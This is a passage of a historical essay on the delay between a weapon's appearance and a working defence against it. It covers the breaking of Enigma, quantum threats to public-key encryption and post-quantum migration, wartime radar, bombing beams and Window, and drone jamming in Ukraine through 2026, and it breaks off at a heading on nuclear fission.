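Enigma operators chose a three-letter key for each message and had to tell the recipient what it was. Until September 1938, an operator set the rotors to that day's shared position, typed the three letters twice in case of garbled reception, and put the six resulting letters at the head of the message. Marian Rejewski, a 27-year-old mathematician at the Polish cipher bureau, exploited the repetition. In every message, the first and fourth letters stood for the same unknown letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

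Rejewski (1980), in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, gives an example with three messages that begin dmq vbn, von puy and puc fmq. Linking each message's first letter to its fourth gives the chain d–v–p–f. With about 80 messages from the same day, Rejewski could extend every chain until it closed into a loop. On his example day, the letters formed two loops of ten, two loops of two and two single letters.

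The plugboard changed which letters appeared in the loops but not their lengths. If a cable swapped d and k, for instance, k took d's place. The lengths depended only on the rotors and reflector, so Rejewski could ignore the 100 billion plugboard arrangements while he looked for the rotor setting.

Before Rejewski could do that, he had to work out the wiring. He wrote the encipherment of the six letters as six equations with three unknowns: the plugboard, the right-hand rotor, and everything beyond that rotor. He never established whether the equations could be solved with all three unknown. In December 1932 he received German key tables, which Hans-Thilo Schmidt, who worked at the German cipher office, had sold to French intelligence. The tables listed the plugboard settings, which removed one unknown. Rejewski could then solve for the right-hand rotor, and because the Germans changed the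 order of the rotors from time to time, each of the three was at some point in that position. He also had to guess how the plugboard connected to the rotors. He tried alphabetical order, which the British had never tried, and it was correct.

The stolen tables saved time, but Rejewski might have managed without them. He thought he could also have solved the equations using messages from two days that shared a rotor setting but not a plugboard setting, and he expected such a pair to occur within several hundred days.

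### German changes and Allied answers, 1937 to 1942

The Poles built copies of the machine and a device that measured loop lengths, and used the device to catalogue all 105,456 rotor settings. They could then look up a day's setting from its loops. The Germans installed a new reflector in November 1937, which made the catalogue obsolete. On 15 September 1938 they stopped using a shared daily position, so the Poles had no more loops to collect.

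Operators still typed each key twice, and sometimes the same cipher letter appeared in both places. Only about 40 per cent of rotor positions allowed this. Henryk Zygalski, Rejewski's colleague, punched those positions as holes in sheets of card. When he stacked enough sheets correctly, only one hole went through the whole stack, at the likely setting. Rejewski designed the bomba, a machine equivalent to six linked Enigmas that searched the positions automatically. According to Wilcox, the sheets and the bomba found settings in two hours or less.

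On 15 December 1938 the Germans issued two more rotors. Operators still used three at a time, but could now arrange them in 60 possible orders instead of six. Rejewski worked out the new wiring, but the bureau would have needed ten times as much equipment to keep up. On 25 July 1939, five weeks before the German invasion, the Poles revealed their methods to French and British codebreakers in Warsaw and gave them copies of the Enigma.

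Alan Turing, a Cambridge mathematician who joined the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, wanted a method that did not depend on the repeated key, because the Germans could drop it at any time, as they did in 1940. His machine, the bombe, used a crib, which was plain text that the codebreakers guessed was in a message. Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, so they could rule out many places where the crib might fit. The bombe then stepped through the rotor positions and rejected those where the crib contradicted the cipher text. Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, added a circuit that used the fact that the plugboard swapped letters in pairs, which cut the surviving positions from thousands to a few. The first operational bombes arrived in August 1940, and Britain eventually built about 210.

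The German navy's messages were harder to read because its operators picked three rotors from eight and followed stricter procedures. The British overcame much of this difficulty with captured equipment. British sailors took rotors from U-boats in 1940 and an Enigma machine from U-110 in May 1941. They also seized cipher documents from German weather ships. According to a digest of research by the historian Timothy Mulligan, published by the Naval Submarine League, the British were reading U-boat messages 26 hours after transmission by October 1941. All 15 Allied convoys that month avoided the U-boat patrol lines.

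On 1 February 1942 the U-boats switched to an Enigma with a fourth rotor, using a new cipher called Triton. The Allies could not read their messages again until mid-December, ten and a half months later. They succeeded partly because of a weather codebook that British sailors had taken from the sinking U-559 in October. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in History* calendar (2023) credits the later American bombes of 1943, designed by the engineer Joseph Desch, with ending the U-boats' advantage.

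The ten-month blackout shows how vulnerable the codebreakers were to a change in the machine, but they kept reading messages from outside the U-boat fleet. Ratcliff reports in *Delusions of Intelligence* that in March 1944 Bletchley Park worked on more than 100,000 messages, not counting naval Enigma, and solved the keys for over half of them. It solved the keys for 62 per cent of air force messages and 30 per cent of army messages.

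### Why German reviews cleared the machine

Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected in September 1941 that the British were reading his ciphers. The naval staff investigated and reported on 24 October. It examined four cases:

- A British message of 6 September had placed U-boats in the southern Atlantic while they were still on their way and keeping radio silence.
- A British submarine had appeared at a remote refuelling rendezvous off the Cape Verde Islands.
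- The British had captured a supply ship and the submarine U-570, and might have an Enigma.
- A British order on shipping routes seemed to reflect knowledge of German patrol patterns.

The staff looked for the most likely explanation of each case and found one that did not involve codebreaking. The U-boats had radioed their positions earlier in the voyage, and one had sunk a tanker. The staff reasoned that a trap would have needed more than one British submarine. The captured crews had had time to destroy the codebooks, and U-570's key tables ran out at the end of October anyway. Ships, aircraft and radio direction-finding could account for the rest. This reasoning was sensible, and some of it was probably true, but four separate innocent explanations should have been less convincing than one. Thimbleby, a computer scientist, sees this as confirmation bias, in which people who believed the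 cipher was secure dismissed contrary evidence as coincidence.

The German army had better evidence from the start. After conquering Poland in 1939, it captured decrypts of German messages, and later it interrogated Polish officers who confirmed that the Poles had read Enigma. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a once-secret American study named after the Polish project, explains why this led to so little. The officers who talked did not know the method, because the Poles had confined it to a few young mathematicians. German specialists identified the repeated key as a weakness and tightened the procedure in 1940. But they thought that exploiting it would have taken a special machine or a huge punched-card operation, and doubted that the Poles had used either. The army probably never told the navy about the decrypts.

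More warnings followed in August 1943. A German agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Allies were reading orders to U-boats, and Allied forces turned up at one U-boat rendezvous after another. Dönitz raised his doubts again in 1943 and 1944, but the staff pointed to radar and direction-finding instead.

Ratcliff describes internal investigations that all certified the German ciphers as secure. Meyer writes that senior German cryptographers insisted after the war that Enigma was unbreakable, but that a captured army war diary and the testimony of more junior staff suggest much more doubt. From 1943 the Germans moved secret messages to cable and courier, split traffic among many more keys and investigated the people who handled the keys, because they had come to suspect that a traitor was giving them away.

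### How much of the delay came from secrecy

A defence gap includes the time the victim takes to notice the attack and the time needed to build a defence. For chlorine, noticing took minutes and the hoods took two months. For Enigma, noticing took longer than building a defence. The fourth rotor shut the Allies out on the day it came into use. A rotor with adjustable notches, which made its stepping less predictable, was ready for production in February 1943. The German authorities delayed a decision because they still considered Enigma secure, and approved the rotor only at conferences between November 1944 and January 1945. A factory had almost finished 12,000 of them when the war ended.

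Practical problems, as well as disbelief, hindered efforts to make Enigma more secure. Another improvement was a reflector that operators could rewire, but the army found it too much trouble and the air force used it incorrectly. German analysts could find the machine's weakness when asked to look for it. In 1944 the navy assigned a young lieutenant named Frowein to study Enigma's security, and within a few months he showed that a crib of 50 letters was enough to break a key.

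The Allies faced the same problem and dealt with it faster. German codebreakers had been reading the cipher that protected Atlantic convoys. After heavy losses in March 1943, the Allies examined the cipher, concluded that it was compromised, and replaced it in June. A navy could therefore detect a broken cipher from its own losses, though the Allies took care to make this difficult for Germany. They used radio deception and often sent an aircraft to "discover" a U-boat before they attacked it.

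According to *Delusions of Intelligence*, Britain did not officially admit that Enigma had been broken until 1974, 29 years after the German surrender and more than 41 years after the first break. Rejewski wrote accounts in 1942 and 1967, but they went into archives in London and Warsaw. His 1980 paper was the first publication of the mathematics.

### Shor's algorithm

Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over an open line. RSA, one of the main systems, relies on a number N that is the product of two large primes. Anyone may know N, but deciphering the messages requires knowing the primes. RSA-2048 uses an N of 2,048 binary digits, which no ordinary computer can factor in a useful time by any known method.

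Shor turned factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, one picks a number that shares no factor with it, such as 7. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Half of that length is 2, and 7 to the power of 2 is 49. One less and one more than 49 are 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with it is 5, which are the two prime factors of 15. Some starting numbers fail, in which case one picks another.

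For a 2,048-digit N, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can put its quantum bits, or qubits, into a combination of many states and use interference between them to find the pattern's length. A related method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other main public-key system. Ciphers in which both sides already share a secret key are much less affected.

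### How large the machine would have to be

Qubits make frequent errors, so designers plan to combine many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) includes an estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 6,190 logical qubits and 2.7 billion basic logic operations. The number of physical qubits required depends on the hardware and the error correction, and estimates of it have fallen quickly.

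| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, superconducting | about 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025, superconducting | under 1 million | under a week |
| 2026, "Pinnacle" design | under 100,000 | nearly a month |
| October 2026, cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| October 2026, cat qubits, faster version | about 611,000 | 1.25 hours |

*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) cites the 2019 figure. Craig Gidney of Google made the 2025 estimate. The newest figures come from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), which assumes a kind of superconducting qubit that suppresses one of the two main types of error.

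The estimated number of qubits needed fell by a factor of almost 900 from 2019 to October 2026, but this overstates the progress because the designs assume different hardware. Between the two estimates for conventional superconducting hardware, made six years apart, it fell by a factor of at least 20. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that Pinnacle connects each qubit to ten others in a layout that does not fit on a flat chip, and that its error correction has not yet been extensively simulated. According to the paper, a flat design with half a million qubits, each connected to four others, would be easier to build than a Pinnacle machine with fewer than 100,000.

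That half-million estimate is for 256-bit elliptic curves, which may be broken before RSA. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that a machine using individual atoms as qubits would need 19,000 to 26,000 of them to break an elliptic curve and 67,000 to 102,000 to break RSA-2048, depending on how much of the work runs in parallel. *Brace for impact* (2025) reports a 2023 estimate that breaking an elliptic curve with cat qubits would take 126,133 qubits and about nine hours. The October 2026 figure is at most 30,000 cat qubits and one hour.

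These calculations are all theoretical. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses* reported that, as of November 2026, no known quantum computer could break widely used public-key encryption.

### When it becomes too late to switch

Waiting to upgrade encryption until a quantum computer can break it is risky because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decipher it later, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later". Two computers usually begin a connection with a public-key exchange that sets up a temporary key for the data. If an eavesdropper records both the exchange and the data, a quantum computer could recover the key years later. An upgrade can't protect traffic that has already been recorded.

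A rule associated with the mathematician Michele Mosca puts this as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the switch to new encryption will take, and z the number of years until the machine exists. The data is safe only if x + y < z.

NIST says earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). Suppose a hospital starts switching in 2026, takes ten years, and must keep its records private for 25 years. Then x + y is 35, and the last record it sends under the old encryption needs protection until 2061. If the machine arrives in 2035, z is 9. Even an instant switch would not satisfy the rule, because records the hospital had already sent in 2026 would need protection until 2051. A firm that can switch in five years and needs to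 protect its messages for one year would be safe against a machine in 2035 but not against one in 2030.

Nobody knows z. Hudson argues in *Quantum computing's uncertain timetable* that organisations should therefore ask how long their own switch would take, which many of them don't know either. Digital signatures show who issued a document or software update. A forger needs a working machine at the time of the forgery, so x is roughly zero for signatures, as long as nobody still relies on the old ones once the machine exists.

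### Deadlines and adoption

NIST asked for new algorithms in 2016, 22 years after Shor's paper, and took eight more years to issue the first three standards. The standards rely on mathematical problems that no known quantum method can solve efficiently. No one has proved that such a method can't exist, and some cryptographers want to use the old and new algorithms together during the switch.

US orders from June 2026 require the most sensitive federal systems to set up keys with quantum-resistant methods by the end of 2030 and to use quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. The target for the remaining federal systems is 2035, after which NIST's standards will no longer allow the old public-key methods. Britain also aims for 2035. France's cybersecurity agency will stop vetting products that lack quantum-resistant encryption in 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity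 Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era*. Google, Microsoft and the network company Cloudflare have set themselves a 2029 deadline.

Adoption is uneven. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic reaching it already used the new key exchange. A few companies control the main browsers and networks, so they can switch millions of users at once, but most organisations have to find old encryption in equipment and software from many suppliers. TechRadar's *The quantum deadline is unclear. The need to prepare isn’t* reports that IBM's 2025 readiness index gave the average organisation 25 points out of 100. IBM sells services in this market, and its index measures preparation, not how much traffic is protected.

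### The intervals for Enigma and quantum computers

| | Enigma | Quantum attack on public-key encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery date (D) | late 1932 | 1994 |
| Working weapon (W) | winter of 1932–33, first use | none known by November 2026 |
| Countermeasure (C) | 15 December 1938, overcome by 1940 | standards in August 2024, fielding incomplete |
| Uptake lag (W − D) | weeks | at least 32 years |
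| Defence gap (C − W) | 6 years | negative if the switch finishes first |

The Enigma column counts from Rejewski's discovery about the repeated key. The mathematics he used was over a century old, but no one could apply it to Enigma before the machine existed. The six-year gap understates the German delay, because it ends with the addition of two extra rotors, which stopped the Poles from reading most messages for only about a year. Most of the German forces still had no lasting defence when the war ended, more than 12 years after Rejewski's discovery.

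Neither column has a control date. No treaty banned reading enemy ciphers in war, and the migration deadlines require people to adopt a defence but do not limit who may build a quantum computer.

The quantum column also depends on what governments disclose. TechRadar's *Quantum Q-Day could disrupt the world even sooner than AGI* defines "Q-Day" as the day the world learns that someone has a machine able to break this encryption. A government that built one first would have the same reason to keep it secret as Britain had with Enigma, so the machine could be in use well before Q-Day.

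## Radar and electronic countermeasures, from 1935 to the war in Ukraine

Radar finds distant objects by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. Governments in the 1930s feared the bomber, then about twenty years old, more than any other weapon, and radar was the new defence against it. Robert Watson-Watt, a British radio scientist, and his assistant Arnold Wilkins showed on 26 February 1935 that they could detect an aircraft this way. When war broke out in September 1939, Britain had 21 radar stations covering most of its south and east coasts.

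Once both sides relied on radio, each tried to jam or deceive the other's equipment, and some countermeasures came within days. Russia and Ukraine have competed similarly over drones since 2022. Some countermeasures in that war have taken years, although analysts often describe the cycle of adaptation as lasting weeks.

### How an echo gives the range

A radar transmitter sends out a short pulse of radio waves, and a receiver times the echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light (c), about 300,000 kilometres per second. The pulse travels out and back, so an echo that arrives after time t comes from a range of ct/2. An echo that takes a thousandth of a second comes from about 150 kilometres away.

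Chain Home, the British radar network, sent 25 pulses a second, each up to 25 millionths of a second long. An operator read each echo's delay off a cathode-ray tube, on which a moving spot of light jumped when the echo arrived. The longest pulses covered 7.5 kilometres, so echoes from two aircraft less than about 3.75 kilometres apart in range merged. Operators found an aircraft's direction by comparing the signals from crossed aerials, and its height by comparing those from aerials at different levels on the mast.

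The echo would be hard to detect because it was so faint. Wilkins calculated that it would be 10⁻¹⁹ times as strong as the transmitted signal.

### Thirty years of neglect

Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in the late 1880s and showed that metal reflects them. In the spring of 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer patented a device that used such reflections to detect ships in fog, but he found no buyer. The Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003) notes that little practical progress followed for thirty years.

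Hülsmeyer's customers had some reason to refuse. His transmitter was weak, he could not amplify an echo, and his device gave a ship's direction but not its distance. The physics of reflection was sound, but a useful radar also needed amplifying valves, cathode-ray tubes and powerful short-wave transmitters, which engineers developed over the next few decades, largely for broadcasting and communications.

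Radar's method of finding range came from research on the atmosphere. In 1924 two American physicists, Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve, set out to measure the height of the layer that reflects radio waves back to Earth, by timing how long pulses took to return. Specialists soon saw that the same method could locate objects. The best discovery date for radar is therefore 1924, because few people thought of detection after Hertz discovered radio waves, but by the early 1930s teams in Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan were all working on it.

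Components explain less of the delay after that. W. A. S. Butement and P. E. Pollard, who worked at a British army signals laboratory, built a pulsed radar prototype in 1931, but the War Office was not interested. The next year Post Office engineers reported that passing aircraft disturbed their short-wave reception, which they treated as a nuisance.

### Four years of haste

In November 1932 the politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". The Royal Air Force (RAF) tested the claim in the summer of 1934 with exercises involving up to 350 aircraft. Even though the organisers told the defenders when and where the attacks would come, 70 per cent of the bombers reached their targets unhindered. Britain's only early-warning equipment was a set of concrete mirrors that focused engine noise, which after ten years of work had a range of about five miles under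 most conditions.

The Air Ministry was worried enough to offer £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep at 100 yards with a "death ray". In January 1935 it asked Watson-Watt whether such a weapon was possible. Watson-Watt disguised the question by asking Wilkins how much radio power would heat eight pints of water from 98 to 105 °F at a distance of five kilometres. Wilkins guessed the purpose at once and showed that the required power was unattainable. But he remembered the Post Office report and suggested detecting aircraft instead.

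Within weeks they had tested the idea in a field near Daventry, using a BBC transmitter, a receiver in a van and a Heyford bomber. The detection range was barely eight miles. The Royal Air Force Historical Society remarks that a man up a mast with field glasses could have matched it. The test also used continuous waves, so it could not measure the bomber's distance. On 17 June a pulsed set tracked a flying boat 17 miles away. Detection range reached 40 miles by September and more than 100 by early 1936.

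The team had therefore solved the main technical problem in about a year. They used parts already on sale, because Watson-Watt preferred a "third-best" design now to a better one that might arrive too late. Most of the remaining three and a half years went on production, building and organisation. In a 1937 exercise, Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, heard the bombers pass overhead while his controllers struggled with contradictory reports. He had a telephone network built to bring all sightings to one room, where staff sorted them before passing instructions to pilots. The first five stations began full-time operation in September 1938.

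Comparison with the United States suggests that much of this speed came from fear. American researchers demonstrated radar in December 1934, two months before Daventry, but their government gave it little priority until war looked likely. Several countries had similar components available, which helps explain why they all had radar by the end of the decade. Only Britain, the country most worried about bombers, had a national warning network that directed its fighters.

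In the summer of 1940, Chain Home detected German formations while they were still assembling over France. By one estimate, this warning helped as much as tripling the number of British fighters would have. German aircraft bombed several stations between 12 and 18 August, but the open steel towers survived and the stations were soon working again, so the attackers moved on to other targets. Chain Home helped much less at night, because it could not guide a fighter close enough to see a bomber in the dark.

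### The bombing beams of 1940

German bomber crews also had trouble seeing their targets in the dark. The air force had prepared for this by adapting a landing aid made by the Lorenz company. A transmitter sent Morse dots to one side of a line and dashes to the other. Along the line, the dots filled the gaps between the dashes, so the pilot heard a steady tone.

Engineers had expected the waves to travel in straight lines and be useless beyond the horizon. Alfred Price writes in a paper for the Royal Air Force Historical Society that German tests found a range about 30 per cent greater than expected. An aircraft at 20,000 feet could pick up the signals 250 miles away. Telefunken built a large version called Knickebein, with an aerial 315 feet across. The lane in which a pilot heard the steady tone was 0.3 degrees wide, or about a mile at 200 miles. Crews flew along one beam and dropped their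 bombs where a second beam crossed it.

Most German bombers already carried a suitable landing receiver, so Knickebein needed no special equipment. The receiver also gave the system away when British engineers examined one from a downed bomber and found it far more sensitive than landing required. Prisoners' conversations and deciphered Enigma messages also suggested that the Germans were using a navigation beam. Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, still doubted that a beam could follow the curve of the Earth. In June 1940 the RAF put an amateur-radio receiver from a London shop into an aircraft and sent it up to search for the signals. The crew found two beams that crossed over Derby, where Rolls-Royce made the engines for Britain's fighters.

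The first jammers were modified medical sets that warmed patients' tissues with radio waves. Later transmitters broadcast extra dots, so that a pilot on course seemed to have drifted to one side. German crews came to believe that the British were bending the beams. Some accounts say the British did so deliberately, but the extra dots would have been enough to give that impression. Large-scale bombing began in August 1940, and by October the RAF had a wing dedicated to jamming.

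The Germans had a more accurate system, X-Gerät, which they had first tried over London on 20 December 1939. It worked at a higher frequency, and its main lane was only about 100 yards wide at 200 miles. The bomber crossed one beam ten kilometres before the release point and another five kilometres before it. A clock timed the flight between the two beams, then released the bombs after the same interval. Only one unit had the equipment, and it marked the target for the others with flares.

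R. V. Jones, a physicist in Air Ministry intelligence, correctly guessed how the beams were laid out. But the British had measured the audio tone in the signal as 1,500 hertz when it was really 2,000. They thought the difference would not matter, because a man in a noisy bomber could hardly hear it. On 6 November 1940, a Heinkel bomber came down on the Dorset coast, and the British salvaged its radio set. The set had a filter that passed only 2,000 hertz, so the jamming had had no effect. The correction came too late for the raid of 14 November, which destroyed much of the centre of Coventry. The right tone might not have saved the city, since the night was moonlit and the other crews needed only the flares. The corrected jammers disrupted a raid on Birmingham on the 19th.

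Jones's team was ready for the next system, Y-Gerät, before it came into use. Y-Gerät used a single beam, and a device in the aircraft sent back a signal that let a ground station calculate the distance. The system happened to operate on the same frequency as the BBC's idle television transmitter at Alexandra Palace in London. The British used this transmitter to rebroadcast the returning signal and spoil the distance measurement. They started at low power and raised it over several nights, while German aircrew and ground controllers blamed each other's equipment.

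Britain's response time had fallen from months to days and then to zero, but the bombing continued. A crew that missed a factory by several miles could still hit a city. Germany ended the campaign in May 1941 largely because it needed the aircraft to invade the Soviet Union, so it is hard to say how much of the decline in damage came from jamming.

### Window, and the fear of imitation

Window was the British name for strips of metal foil or metallised paper that aircraft dropped to confuse radar. A strip half as long as the radar's wavelength resonates and reflects far more than its size would suggest. The German Würzburg radar, which aimed guns and searchlights and helped direct night fighters, had a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so strips of about 27 centimetres worked well. A falling bundle produced an echo like a bomber's, and enough bundles hid the real aircraft among false echoes.

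Watson-Watt's 1935 paper discussed how an enemy might counter radar, and in 1937 Jones suggested scattering reflectors from aircraft. The RAF had workable reflectors by the spring of 1942 but did not use them. Churchill explained why in his memoirs (extract in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive). Bomber crews wanted to use the reflectors at once to save their aircraft. Fighter Command wanted to keep them secret until it had a defence against them, because they were so simple that Germany could copy them and blind British radar. On 22 June 1943 Churchill called the two commands together to settle the dispute. By then the German bomber force was in decline, and the British assumed that the Germans had thought of the idea anyway.

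German engineers had tested similar strips, which they called Düppel, but Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, stopped the work in case the British heard of it. Britain and Germany were therefore each keeping secret a technique that the other already knew. Japanese aircraft had dropped their own version over the Solomon Islands in May 1943.

An American trade newsletter, the Heinl Radio Business Letter (1945), instead attributed the fifteen-month wait before the strips came into use to the difficulty of the project. Making and distributing tonnes of foil must have taken some time, but Churchill's account is more convincing because he chaired the meeting that made the decision.

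The RAF first used Window on the night of 24–25 July 1943, in a raid on Hamburg. *Personal Report No 7 on Operational Flight*, in the IBCC Digital Archive, describes crews throwing out one bundle a minute. According to the History Learning Site, the RAF lost 12 bombers, when it would normally have expected to lose about 50. The site also quotes German controllers telling their pilots to "try without your ground control".

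| Night operations by RAF Bomber Command | Share of aircraft lost |
|---|---|
| Ruhr campaign, March to July 1943 | 4.7% |
| First Hamburg raid, 24–25 July | 1.5% |
| All operations in the ten days from 24 July | 3.0% |
| Berlin, 31 August | 7.6% |
| Berlin, 3–4 September | 6.3% |
| Berlin campaign, November 1943 to March 1944 | 5.8% |

RAF studies held that losses of 5 per cent over three months would reduce a bomber force's effectiveness unacceptably, and that 7 per cent would make it ineffective. By that standard, Window had lost its main benefit in a little over five weeks. The table somewhat exaggerates the German recovery, because Berlin is much farther from Britain than Hamburg or the Ruhr, so crews flying there spent longer over defended territory. On 31 August, 16 per cent of the slow Stirling bombers failed to return, according to the Government of Canada's official history chapter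 *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*.

The Germans worked out what had happened almost immediately. A German report that British codebreakers had passed to Churchill by 28 July already mentioned "metal leaves", according to a catalogue entry at The National Archives in London. The German air force then relied on a tactic called Wild Boar, in which fighters gathered over the target and looked for bombers against the light of fires and searchlights. One radar operator, quoted by the Government of Canada, said of his first such night that "radar had nothing to do with our success". By the end of August German aircraft were also dropping parachute flares above the bombers.

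Technical answers took longer than Wild Boar, which was a change of tactics. Engineers modified Würzburg sets to distinguish moving aircraft from drifting foil. A new night-fighter radar, SN-2, came into wide use in early 1944. It worked at a longer wavelength, which the existing strips hardly affected. In July 1944 a German crew landed an aircraft with SN-2 at an English airfield by mistake, and within two weeks British bombers were dropping strips of the right length.

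Fighter Command had been right to expect imitation. German bombers dropped foil over Britain in October 1943, less than three months after Hamburg, but they were too few to gain much from it. If the RAF's loss rate over the whole Ruhr campaign had been only 3.0 per cent, it would have lost about 315 fewer aircraft. Using foil earlier would have saved far fewer than that, because the Germans would also have started to recover earlier.

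Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the German night fighters, defended the timing of Britain's use of Window after the war. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, he believed German industry could have produced radars resistant to Window if it had appeared sooner, but had no spare capacity by July 1943. Kammhuber had reason to blame the factories, since Window had wrecked the system he built. Still, a surprise that would last only weeks was more useful when Britain had a large bomber force to exploit it.

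### Drones and jamming in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Most of the small drones in Ukraine fly by radio link, which a defender can jam by broadcasting noise on the same frequency. The operator can then switch frequencies until the defender jams the new one too. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, estimated that each round of new drones and new defences takes between two weeks and three months, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The war correspondent David Kirichenko gave a similar estimate of typically a few months and sometimes a few weeks. *Drones in modern warfare*, a study published by the Australian Army's research centre and based partly on interviews from 2024 to 2026, also found that adaptation had accelerated. These are the judgements of well-placed observers, and nobody has published a full count of the cycles.

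Changes that needed new hardware took longer. In August 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable back to the operator, so they have no radio link to jam. Russia concentrated them on the single supply road behind Ukraine's incursion into the Kursk region, and Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* reports that Ukraine was copying the idea by mid-2025 and later approved more than 80 designs. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth.

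Ukraine had copied Russia's fibre-optic drones in less than a year, but to protect themselves its soldiers still had to cut the cable, kill the operator or shoot the drone down. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects of battlefield air interdiction* urged Ukraine and its partners to invest in defences that do not depend on jamming. One such defence is a gun turret that finds and tracks drones automatically and fires when a soldier presses a button. Forsal's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym* reports that just over ten units had received it, at a time when Russia already had fibre-optic drones with a range of 50 kilometres. That is too few for a front of this length, so Ukraine still lacks an adequate defence more than two years after the drones appeared in numbers.

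The contest over long-range drones has been slower still. Russia began launching propeller-driven Shaheds, an Iranian design, at Ukrainian cities in 2022. They are cheap and fly at less than 200 kilometres per hour, and Ukraine could not afford to fire an expensive missile at each one. In April 2024 a state technology programme held a competition for small drones that could chase and destroy others. The resulting interceptors cost an estimated $1,000 to $2,000 each, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*. Mobile teams on the ground have also been "increasingly successful", according to Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence institute (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). Together with older defences, these measures raised the interception rate to about 90 per cent.

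Russia responded with jet engines. Ukrainian military data in Outlook India's *Russia's Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine's Air-Defence Gap*, which relays Reuters reporting, show that launches of faster drones, flying at 240 to 500 kilometres per hour, rose from about 450 in June 2026 to 2,850 in August. At a trial in early July, several Ukrainian interceptors became hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 kilometres per hour, and others crashed. In September, Katola (2026) reported in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that the faster drones could cut a gun crew's reaction time from about a minute to six seconds.

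By then a new interceptor had destroyed its first jet drones, less than three months after the failed trial. Interception rates improved in October, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026), but about a third of the jet drones still got through. *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026) lists six ways Ukrainians shot down jet drones within 13 days in November. One was a laser, which a presidential adviser considered too new for mass production.

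Some cycles end with an administrative decision. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian forces in Ukraine from using Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's quest to intensify the theater-wide battlefield air interdiction campaign* found that this quickly made it harder for Russia to hit distant supply routes. Russia had already begun linking drones into relay networks as a substitute and was looking for others.

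Captured hardware and intercepted messages suggest that Russia innovates more slowly than Ukraine but produces proven designs in larger numbers, according to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*. By 2026, Russia was making 5,800 Shahed-type drones a month, about 3,000 of them jet-powered.

### Why some answers took days and others years

| Weapon or method | Working date | Answer | Defence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
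| Bomber | January 1915, first airship raid on Britain | Chain Home, September 1939 | nearly 25 years |
| X-Gerät | 20 December 1939, first trial over London | corrected jamming, 19 November 1940 | 11 months |
| Y-Gerät | winter of 1940–41 | television transmitter | about zero |
| Window | 24 July 1943, first RAF use | Wild Boar and flares, by 31 August | about 5 weeks |
| Fibre-optic drones | August 2024, first use at scale | gun turrets, in few units | over 2 years, still open |
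| Jet drones | June 2026, 450 launches | new interceptors, partial | at least 5 months, still open |

The bomber row measures the time until the first national radar network, although guns and fighters were already inflicting heavy losses on aircraft raiding London by 1918. No row includes a date for arms controls. Governments agreed in 1899 to ban dropping explosives from balloons for five years, but Germany and France did not join the 1907 renewal. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited some radars, but as part of its restrictions on missile defence.

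In the cases with the quickest answers, defenders could observe the weapon in use and obtain samples of it. They could pick up the same radio beams that guided the bombers, and the foil dropped over Germany was on the ground the next morning. The Germans who used Enigma had no such evidence, since codebreakers only listen. In the Heinkel on the Dorset coast, British engineers found a filter that they had not guessed at from the signal alone.

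The countermeasures in these cases also required only small changes. The British changed an audio tone, borrowed a television transmitter or cut foil to a different length, and German pilots could fly Wild Boar missions in fighters they already had. Ukrainian engineers have plenty of wreckage from jet and fibre-optic drones and know how both work. But to stop these drones they need faster interceptors and thousands of guns, which take much longer to produce than a new jamming signal.

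## From nuclear fission to the atomic bomb, 1938 to 1945

Fourteen months after the discovery of fission, two physicists in Birmingham calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235. The United States government did not give the work top priority until September 1942. It then took almost three years to build the factories, produce the material and test a bomb. The test came 79 months after the discovery, and more than four-fifths of that time came after the estimate that made the weapon look practical.

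### Fission and the chain reaction

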